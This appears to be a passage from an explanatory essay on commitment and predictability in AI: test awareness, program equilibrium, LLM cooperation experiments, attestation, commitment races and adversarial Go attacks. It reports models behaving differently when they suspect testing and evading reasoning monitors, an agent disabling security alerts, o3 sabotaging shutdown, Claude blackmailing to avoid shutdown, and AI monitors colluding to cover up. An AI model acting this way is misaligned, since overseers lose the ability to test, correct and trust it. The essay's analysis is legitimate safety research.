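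Some recent models seem to behave better when they think they are being tested. Anthropic reduced the activity inside Claude Opus 4.6 that represents being tested, and certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told two of Anthropic's models that their task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which the model took an improper shortcut fell from 57% to 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for the newer Fable 5.2. The author calls this result, from a single artificial task, very tentative.

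According to Infobae, two OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in records of the company's coding tool. All six behaved worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

The models' success depended on what they took the test to be for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers warn that their tests matched real cases only approximately. Still, a tester can't correct for models recognising tests by assuming that their real behaviour is always somewhat worse than their behaviour in the test.

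It can even be hard to say what a model believes. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that some models reasoned about oversight so elaborately that its researchers had trouble telling whether the models thought they were being tested.

The latest system cards show models recognising tests more often, but leave the effect on their behaviour unclear. Anthropic scored how often the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card gives almost no information about which way those choices went or by how much, so it is hard to know how far to discount the results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and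 Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. One outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### How much of Newcomb's predictor is real

Developers have all four kinds of access to their own models, and the models still surprise them. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Infobae describes an agent at OpenAI that turned off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. Predicting this would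 have required someone to think of testing that instruction in that system.

Real predictors of AI systems exist, and for common behaviour in ordinary situations they are much more accurate than the 50.05% that Newcomb's problem requires. They are less accurate for rare actions, long tasks that involve tools, and situations nobody has tried.

Testers also lack an advantage that Newcomb's predictor has, which is that its forecast already takes into account everything the agent knows about the predictor. A tester sees what a model does when it may suspect a test, and has to infer what it will do when it doesn't. If the model acts on its suspicion, her forecast is accurate only for situations where it suspects a test.

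A model can remove this problem by behaving the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which Anthropic asks for in its constitution for Claude. Such a model would be like the abstainer in Newcomb's problem, and testing it would be informative even if it recognised every test. But a tester who sees only good behaviour can't tell it apart from a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test, so she may reasonably give both the same limited trust.

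## Can an AI system give up an option in a way others can check?

Testers would have less to worry about if a system handed its decision to something they could fully inspect, such as a short program, or signed a contract that made misbehaving too expensive. Either step would make the system a binder, like the agent that bolted down the thousand dollars before the prediction. Game theorists worked out what such decision-making programs can achieve long before language models could write them.

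### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's code as input, and the actions the two programs output determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players play only once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other loses 1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs and describes Tennenholtz's solution, a program now known as CliqueBot. CliqueBot compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two match character for character, and otherwise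 betrays.

When both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else is betrayed and gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Submitting CliqueBot is a precommitment, because the player gives up the chance to betray another CliqueBot. This benefits the player only because the other program can read the code and respond to it. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit a program that always betrays, since that program betrays whatever the other's code is.

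However, two CliqueBots that follow exactly the same rule will defect against each other if one names a variable differently. Players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and a company that fixed a bug in its copy would lose everyone else's cooperation.

Checking whether the other program behaves like CliqueBot, whatever its text, would be an improvement, but no procedure can do this correctly for every possible program. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that this follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. Running the other program doesn't always work either. If each program starts by running the other, neither finishes unless something cuts the chain short, as the 1% chance did in the nested simulations.

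### Cooperation by proof

Bárász and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a program could look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell later studied a version with a limited search, called DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"). DupocBot goes through every proof up to a set length in a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of logic. It cooperates if one of these proofs shows that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

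No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and its proof system proves only true statements. It betrays a program that always betrays, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as the limit on proof length is high enough.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. One might expect both to betray, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. That seems to require a proof that the other has a proof, and so on without end, which no finite proof could contain.

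Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". Anyone who reads the code can see that if a short enough proof of P exists, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. So the formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". According to a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

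Löb's argument uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove that L has a proof, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. We already know that if P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true. That is what L states, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

DupocBot has a limit on the length of its proofs, which Löb's original theorem does not cover. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the result holds for every limit above some threshold, though they don't calculate the threshold. They also checked their proofs by computer.

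The same reasoning shows that two copies of a more trusting program will betray each other. This program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will betray it. Let P be the statement "this program betrays its copy". If P has a short enough proof, the program finds it and betrays, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.

When the trusting program meets DupocBot, it cooperates and DupocBot betrays it. Duclaux and colleagues settled this previously open question with a symmetry argument. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "betray" are swapped. Swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot is never exploited, so it must be the one that betrays.

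Being visibly unable to betray doesn't protect a program either. PrudentBot, another proof-based program, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would betray a program that always betrays. An unconditional cooperator doesn't meet the second condition, so PrudentBot betrays it. In these games, it helps a program to be unable to betray programs that cooperate but ready to betray all others.

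DupocBot can also betray a program that was going to cooperate. Suppose the other program searches for one particular target and cooperates with everyone else. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove that this search fails, and the proof may be longer than its limit. For reasons like this, Duclaux and colleagues could settle only 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs.

Nobody could use DupocBot as it stands, because searching through every possible proof would take far too much computing. The researchers worked out what the programs do mathematically, without running them. A player could perhaps avoid the search by sending a proof along with its program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But the player would still need a program whose behavior can be proved, and language models aren't programs of this kind.

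### Knowing a little about the other program

An AI agent can rarely read another agent's exact code. It may be able to send the other agent some queries, or know only that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial knowledge by giving each program probabilities about which program it faces. The probabilities depend on the program it really faces but don't necessarily identify it.

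Each program then cooperates if the total probability of the programs it is willing to cooperate with reaches a threshold, called its *caution* level. The transparency of the game is the share of a program's initial uncertainty about its opponent that the signal removes on average. It ranges from 0, where a program learns nothing from the signal, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it is playing.

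The researchers used a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, the trusting program, and programs that always cooperate or always betray. They raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculated the equilibria at each step. They also simulated populations in which programs became more common if they earned more than average. One type of signal tended to make programs that behaved alike hard to tell apart, while the other tended to do this for programs with similar code.

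Below a certain level of transparency, no equilibrium had full cooperation, and almost every population ended up betraying. At or above that level, every simulated population reached full cooperation. With the signal based on behaviour, the levels were:

| Caution level | Lowest transparency at which full cooperation appears |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
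| 1.0 | 1.00 |

At a caution level of 0.8, for example, every population betrayed when transparency was 0.47, and every population cooperated when it was 0.48. All the programs in a run had the same caution level, which probably helps explain why the change is so sudden. When the signal was based on code, cooperation at a caution level of 0.5 needed a transparency of only 0.07.

At full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, and unconditional cooperators survived alongside it in 962. Three of the other programs could have invaded a population made up only of unconditional cooperators. When the researchers added two programs designed to trick particular provers, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation.

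These results probably overstate the benefits of partial transparency, because the library of programs was fixed. Nobody in the experiment could write a new program that sent a cooperator's signal and then betrayed. A theorem in the paper covers the case where each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but can take any action. Equilibria in which players don't randomise then have only the outcomes they have in the ordinary game, which means mutual betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma. The amount of information about a program matters less than whether that information would change if the program were going to behave differently. Duclaux and colleagues apply this to testing from outside, where a program can behave in any way on inputs that it can tell apart from the test.

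They think the cooperation could be harmful. Some safety methods have AI systems monitor or argue against each other, and each system must be willing to report the other's misbehaviour. If each would gain from reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means covering up. People who rely on such methods may want the systems to know as little as possible about each other, because each system's ability to betray the other protects those people.

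### What language models do with such programs

Another program can learn very little about how a language model will behave by reading its code, because most of the code is weights, and the model's behaviour isn't obvious from them. Lin and colleagues point out that feeding one network's weights into another would take an impractical amount of computing. The usual solution is to have the model write a short ordinary program that plays for it.

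Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can read such programs. They took 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly about 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive strategy names, and 84% when they replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did significantly worse on programs that randomise.

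That accuracy is better than the 75% that Gauthier's cooperators needed in a population split equally between cooperators and opportunists. But the test was easier than real life in two ways. A program that waited until round eleven to betray would count as cooperative, and the people who wrote the strategies weren't trying to fool a language model.

The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two copies each wrote a program to play ten rounds, after seeing the program the other had written in the previous stage. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and can take coins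 that belong to the other.

Only the deceptive agents often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the opening stage, and after that mainly on how the opponent had played.

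Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which types would spread under evolution in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-honest and an all-deceptive population were stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over completely. So these experiments show that models can write programs for such games, but they give only weak evidence that giving up an option in code makes the models cooperate. Players could already reward and punish each other over the ten rounds, and the model could write a different program for the next stage.

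### Mediators and contracts

A model can give up an option more directly if someone offers to enforce an agreement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. In one of them, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

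In some versions of the games, models could hand their decision to a *mediator*, which follows a published rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule would be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to betray for anyone who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 by also delegating and at most 1 by staying out.

In other versions, players could sign a *contract* that moved points between them depending on what they did. If the contract moves 2 points from a lone betrayer to the other player, the betrayer ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The contract penalises betrayal, whereas a mediator removes the option for anyone who delegates.

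The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. The researchers compared these with repeated play against the same partner and with play against a series of partners whose past behaviour was visible. In the table, 0% is the average payoff if everyone betrays and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after the more successful models have become more common.

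| Arrangement | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with a simple record | 32% | not measured |
| Changing partners, with a fuller record | 23% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without such an arrangement, all the models except the older GPT-4o betrayed almost every time. Contracts worked best partly because one well-designed proposal was often enough, and players nearly always accepted the winning one. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to use the mediator even when it would have helped them. After selection, models also cooperated nearly as well in repeated play, where no one gives up any options, so commitment matters most when two agents won't meet again.

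Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for particular pairs. A bigger limitation is that the experiment enforced every contract automatically. No model could refuse to pay, and nobody could replace a model after it had signed.

### Who still has the option?

Duclaux and colleagues' programs can't change after the other side has read them, but an AI system that a company runs can change at any time. Its developer can retrain or replace it, and an operator (a business that uses it in its own product) can give it new instructions. People at either company may also have the password to the account that the system controls, which would let them do what the system can't.

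Even if Alice somehow establishes that Bobble's AI can't steal her $100,000, Bobble might replace the AI once it has the money. If the chance of that is *h*, her expected gain in thousands of dollars is 25 × (1 − h) − 100 × h, which is positive only when *h* is below 20%. Bobble would make $150,000 by replacing the AI and only $25,000 by leaving it alone, so Alice should expect the replacement unless something prevents it.

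The limit on Schelling's buying agent was credible because the board couldn't meet again for months, but the company behind an AI system can change its limit at any time. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that owners can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human agent's, so they may be tempted to negotiate through a stubborn one. If both sides do this, they may fail to reach agreements that would have helped both. A stubborn agent influences the other side only if they believe its owner won't step in when the deal is about to collapse.

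An AI system could make its promises more credible by resisting changes to its goals. Hadfield and Koh mention tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people who it believed were trying to shut it down. Developers have good reason to train such resistance out of their models. But the more completely a developer can correct its system, the less others can rely on the system's promises unless the developer makes promises too.

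### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Anyone can keep a copy, examine it and go on running it, even if the developer later trains a different version. This protects people who run the model themselves from changes they didn't ask for.

Publishing the weights does much less for Alice, because Bobble may be running a modified version on its own computers. Publication also lets anyone retrain the model to remove the disposition that made it trustworthy. Lin and colleagues' point about networks implies that Alice can test the weights but can't tell what the model will do by reading them.

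Alice would often be better served if Bobble published a small program that controls the money. The AI could then choose the investments while the program refuses any withdrawal except to Alice's own account. As with the time lock on a bank vault, Alice wouldn't need to understand the AI. This works only for promises that a simple rule can express, and "don't steal" is much easier to write down than "invest prudently". She would also need to know that Bobble is really running that program.

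### Hardware that reports what it is running

Some processors can help with this by running a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if even one character of the program does, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. Alice can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a program she has inspected. Engineers call this *remote attestation*.

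Attestation could cover the model's weights, its instructions and the program that controls the account. If the password to the account exists only inside the sealed area, and the hardware releases it only to a program with the right fingerprint, Bobble's staff can't use it either. If they replaced the AI, the new one would be locked out. This makes an AI system something close to a submitted program in Tennenholtz's sense. Agents from competing companies could also use attestation to check each other's code without publishing it, if both trusted an inspector who had seen the code.

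Several problems remain:

- A fingerprint identifies a program, but Alice must still find out how that program behaves. If it is a language model, she is back to testing it.
- She has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the secret key, which security researchers have managed to do with past designs.
- Sealing a program makes it hard to repair. If Bobble can install updates, it has got its option back, and if nobody can, every mistake is permanent. Requiring Alice's agreement to each update is a possible compromise.
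- The hardware can stop Bobble from misusing the password, but can't stop it from switching off the computer. A promise *not* to do something survives this much better than a promise to do something later, such as paying the driver after the ride.

A hitchhiker with such a device could lock the reward inside it before leaving the desert, so that he couldn't get it back by refusing to pay. If he unplugged the device at home, neither he nor the driver would get the reward.

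### The right to be sued

These devices are all meant to make betrayal impossible. The law usually leaves people the option and makes it expensive instead. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling remarks that companies have a right to be sued as well as a right to sue. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts, because it could not make a binding promise.

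If Alice can sue Bobble, it doesn't matter to her whether a theft results from the AI's decision, new instructions or the AI's replacement. Bobble gains 125 more by stealing than by behaving honestly. If Alice were certain to win back her 100 and the 25 she should have earned, Bobble would gain nothing from the theft. If she had only an even chance of winning, the court would have to award more than 250 to deter the theft.

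In the original story, though, Bobble's AI fakes a malfunction, so a court would have to distinguish theft from an honest error in a system whose reasons nobody can reliably read. Making Bobble pay for both kinds of loss would solve this, but it would also make Bobble insure customers against real accidents. The law is also little help against a company that is bankrupt, anonymous or out of reach abroad, and lawsuits are too slow for AI agents that make thousands of small deals an hour.

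Lawmakers could go further and let an AI system own property and be liable for its own contracts. It could then promise something that its developer hadn't promised, and lose money if it broke the promise. But the penalty would deter the system only if it cared about losing money, and its developer decides, as far as training allows, what it cares about. A company could also have an AI system with almost no assets make risky promises, so that customers could sue the system but not the company. People who make contracts with AI systems would want the developer to have no access to the system's property, and to remain liable if it retrained the system to break a contract.

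A developer's promise to an AI system has a similar problem. The developer might offer the system something in return for admitting that its goals differ from the developer's. The system couldn't go to court if the developer broke the promise, and the developer could retrain it to stop wanting what it was promised.

### Bargains without a court

A court can make promises credible only if it is stronger than the parties. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers future AI systems with roughly as much power as humanity and goals that conflict with ours. He applies a model political scientists use to explain why wars happen even though they destroy things both sides want.

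Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10 units. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side on average, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than 40. They will still fight if they disagree enough about who would win. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

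A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds, if those odds are about to change. Say that the AI systems' chance of winning will rise to 80% next year, and the resources will be divided then. War will be worth 70 to them and only 10 to humanity, so they will accept no less than 70. Humanity would then get at most 30, but it would get 40 on average by fighting now. Both sides would prefer a binding promise to split the resources equally to war now, but the AI systems can't make one, because nobody will be able to stop them from demanding more next year.

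Goldstein expects such shifts because more data and computing power can bring sudden new abilities, and because AI systems may improve themselves. He adds that enemies who can't make binding agreements often limit their wars by respecting obvious lines, such as borders or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians of their own, so there may be fewer lines that each side can expect the other to respect.

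AI systems might be able to make promises we can check by showing us their code, as in program equilibrium, but a treaty written in code needs hardware that neither side can tamper with. The growth in abilities that makes the promise necessary would also help AI systems break that hardware. The treaty would also bind only the AI systems, because humans have no source code to submit.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, giving AI systems territory or a role in democratic institutions, and capping how fast their capabilities grow. A cap would address the changing odds most directly, because a promise to split the resources equally is easier to keep while the two sides remain equally strong. But the cap is itself a promise to leave an option unused, and competing developers would have to make it.

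## When does visible inflexibility cost more than it brings?

An agent that gives up an option to get a better outcome from a predictor usually loses that option in its other interactions too. Suppose an agent faces many choices that look exactly like Newcomb's problem. In a share *q* of them, a perfect predictor has filled the boxes. In the rest, someone decided whether to fill the opaque box without regard to the agent, perhaps by tossing a coin.

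Where there is a predictor, an agent that can take only the opaque box ends up $999,000 ahead of one that always takes both. Everywhere else, the inflexible agent leaves $1,000 behind, whatever the opaque box holds. It does better on average when

q × 999,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000

which simplifies to *q* > 0.001. One real predictor in a thousand is enough.

If the transparent box holds *t* and the opaque box holds *M* or nothing, visible inflexibility brings more than it costs only when *q*, the share of problems with a real predictor, is greater than *t*/*M*. With $1,000 in the transparent box, *q* must be above 10% if the opaque prize is $10,000, and above 50% if it is $2,000.

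Schelling's house buyer, who bets that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him, is closer to the second case. Suppose he would otherwise have paid $18,000. If the seller gives way, the bet gains him $2,000. If the seller won't go below $17,000, he loses a purchase that would have left him $2,000 better off. So he should make the bet only if more than half of the sellers he might face would give way.

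These sums compare the inflexible agent with one that always takes both boxes. An agent that could tell the two kinds of problem apart would do better than either, because it could take the thousand whenever nobody had made a forecast. An agent can also lose much more from lacking an option than the option would have paid, and the sums leave out that extra loss.

### Opponents who profit from a forecast

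Newcomb's predictor gives a million dollars to an agent that predictably takes only one box, but other predictors take money from anyone they can predict. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins a penny if the sides match while the other wins a penny if they differ. If the player who wants them to differ can show only heads, she loses every round to an opponent who knows this. If she shows heads 60% of the time and he knows it, he can always show heads and win an average of 0.2 pennies a round. To keep him from gaining an advantage, she has to show heads and tails with equal probability.

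The Death in Damascus problem is a version of this game in which losing means death, and some learning systems never settle on a policy for it. It comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), in which a man who meets Death in Damascus flees to Aleppo and finds that Death's appointment with him was there all along.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put dollar values on the problem. A causal decision theorist values her life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death's forecasts are perfect. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she thinks there is a 90% chance that Death is in Damascus, so she values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she comes to expect Death in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. Her beliefs settle only when she thinks there is a 50.05% chance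 that she will stay. Death has foreseen her choice, so she dies whether she stays or flees.

Soares and Levinstein discuss a further case, taken from Ahmed, in which a man offers to sell you a coin for $1, and even Death can't predict how it will land. If you buy the coin and let it choose your city, you survive half the time, which is worth $499 on average after the price of the coin. If you don't, you die. On the versions of causal decision theory they discuss, you should refuse the coin, because one city or the other always seems to be worth at least $500. They find it hard to believe that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse it.

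A man chained to a post in Damascus is no worse off than a free man whose every move Death foresees, since both die. But the chain takes away his chance to be unpredictable, which is worth more the worse Death is at forecasting. If Death were right about free people only 70% of the time, a free man would survive 30% of the time, while the chained man would still always die because even a poor forecaster can predict where he will be.

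The effect of having only one option also depends on which option it is. Soares and Levinstein add Mount Olympus to the story. Dying there is worth $500 to you because you get to speak with the gods, while surviving there costs you a dollar. Someone who can only go to Olympus gets $500, and someone who predictably chooses between the two cities gets nothing.

### Practising against a copy

Inflexibility is a worse problem for software than for a person, because an opponent can practise against a copy of the program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo could play any legal move, but its policy was fixed.

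Researchers trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo, which it could query to see how KataGo would respond to a position. This took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary then won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it played badly enough to lose to amateurs. It lured KataGo into letting a large ring of KataGo's own stones be captured. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of its games against the adversary.

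KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like these, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the same adversary further and raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computing that the defence had taken.

They then tried two other defences:

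- They ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to deal with it. The final program reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a newly trained one won 90% of games with 26% of the program's computing, and another won 81% with 5%.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was to blame. It played at a professional level and lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

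The defences did make attacks less reliable, and attacks required more resources. The adversary that won 81% of the time against moderate search won only 4% when the defended program searched eight times as much. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explained why the weakness is hard to remove. Rings of stones are rare when KataGo plays itself, and they come in a vast number of variants that it has to learn almost separately, while an adversary needs only one variant that KataGo hasn't learned.

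Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any *fixed* attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The side that stops learning is therefore the one at risk, so they suggest defences that update the program while an adversary tries to learn its weaknesses.

This happens outside Go too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers froze policies from several training methods in a two-player game and trained a new learner against each. The learner eventually won more than half its games against every policy. If a company's purchasing agent runs on a published model, a supplier could exploit it the same way by rehearsing the negotiation a thousand times beforehand.

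Removing options can hurt such agents directly. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) let an adversary choose which actions to remove from agents trained through self-play on poker variants and other games. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2-fold in a game with 50 states to 4.8-fold in one with 5,531. More training didn't repair the damage. An opponent who can choose which option an agent loses will choose one it needs, so the agent should consider what the observer stands to gain before giving up any option.

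### Two agents that can't back down

In Parfit's example, two islanders die because one is sure to carry out his threats and the other is sure to ignore them. Each disposition had helped its holder against someone more flexible.

The game of Chicken shows how such pairs come about. Driving straight while the other driver swerves is worth 1, swerving alone is worth −1, and a crash is worth −10. Suppose that two drivers who can both still steer will both swerve and get 0. Before the race, each may throw out her steering wheel, but she has to decide without knowing whether the other has done so. If the other has done it with probability *p*, her averages are:

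throwing out the wheel: (1 − p) × 1 − 10 × p = 1 − 11p

keeping it: −p

A driver should throw out her steering wheel if *p*, the chance that the other driver throws out hers, is below 10%. In the equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each throws out her wheel 10% of the time, they crash in 1% of races, and each gets an average payoff of −0.1. Both would be better off if the wheels were welded on. There are also equilibria in which one driver always throws out her wheel and gets 1, while the other never does and gets −1, so each driver would prefer to be the one who throws out her wheel.

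Daniel Kokotajlo calls this rush to bind oneself a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. They are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat. Whoever binds itself first can therefore largely control what the other does. An agent is first in this sense if the other learns of its commitment while still able to adjust its own, regardless of clock time. Each agent is thus under pressure to commit before it has learned or thought very much.

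In his example, two AI systems separately decide to punish bullies heavily, but they use different formulas for a fair bargain. Suppose the two systems, A and B, are dividing 100 units, and B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the largest product of the two shares, which is 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, which is 67 for A and 33 for B. If A is bound to insist on 67 and B on 50, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in a war that neither wanted.

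Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems could fail to foresee this, because they are under pressure to commit early, before they have worked it out. Brutal threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, but he thinks this may not hold for AI. A program can bind itself by changing its own code, which makes its threats more credible than most human ones, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain that it is a big problem. His argument is theoretical, and in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, language models that proposed contracts and voted on them before anyone was bound cooperated most of the time. Races to commit are most dangerous where no such procedure exists.

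One remedy is a waiting period in which agents announce commitments that don't yet bind them, see what the others have announced, and then confirm or withdraw. This would have saved the two drivers, but the agents need some way to enforce the delay, and they may compete to confirm last.

An agent could also avoid learning anything about the others until it has committed, so that their threats can't influence its choice. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, relied on this idea. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

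Softer commitments would limit the damage in a similar way. B could accept A's demand for 67 slightly less than 75% of the time instead of punishing it. A would then average a little under 50, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than B thinks fair. About three meetings in four would end in a deal, even though the two would still disagree about which split is fair.

### News that arrives too late

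An agent that removes an option has to guess what it will need later. Economists have studied this problem mainly in people who save too little. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) describe someone who will be tempted to overspend but will also learn more about how much she needs to spend. She should fix her spending now if she expects only temptation, and keep every option if she expects only new information. They ask which options she should keep when she expects both.

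Suppose she has $100 to divide between spending and saving, and her utility from each is logarithmic, so each further dollar matters less. Spending will turn out to be either 0.8 or 1.2 times as important to her as saving, with equal probability. By her current preferences, she should spend about $44 if her need is low and $55 if it is high. But when the time comes, she will give savings only a fraction β of the weight she gives them now.

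| Weight on savings when the time comes (β) | Best set of options to leave herself |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.82 | Spend $44 or $55, and nothing else |
| Between 0.67 and 0.82 | Two amounts, but not the ideal ones |
| Below 0.67 | Spend $50, whatever happens |

With a β of 0.9 and a low need, she would like to spend $47. If she can only choose between $44 and $55, she takes the $44, the amount she wanted beforehand. When β is in the middle range, she is too tempted for this to work. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013), which corrects two of the original results, shows that the best scheme may then make her throw some money away if she takes the larger amount.

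When her need can take any value within a range, the best scheme always includes a minimum level of savings. If her need is at the top of the range, she would spend more than her earlier self would want in any circumstances, so leaving her a choice there is worthless. Below that point, her choices reflect information that nobody had when she made the rule. Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to citizens who cap the spending of a government that values spending more than they do.

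An agent that gives up options to win someone's trust faces a similar trade-off, and it too should rarely give up all of them. Amador and colleagues note that a saver could write her needs into a contract and avoid temptation altogether if an outsider could verify them. Likewise, a cashier can safely have access to a vault that opens only when the fire brigade confirms a fire. But if the cashier alone decides what counts as an emergency, a robber with a gun can force him to declare one.

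Unlike real agents, the saver in the model also knows every kind of news that might arrive and how likely each is. For example, the published program that lets Bobble's AI pay out money only to Alice's own account works well until a thief takes over that account. The AI might notice the theft and still be unable to send the money anywhere else.

### When the reward stops

An agent may lose an option permanently, even though the observer can stop paying at any time. Suppose the opaque box holds $2,000 when the predictor expects one-boxing, and the agent faces the problem once a month. Bolting down the transparent box gains the agent $1,000 a month while the predictor is there and costs it $1,000 a month after the predictor leaves. If the predictor stays for a year, the losses cancel out the gain a year after it leaves, and they continue for as long as the box is bolted down.

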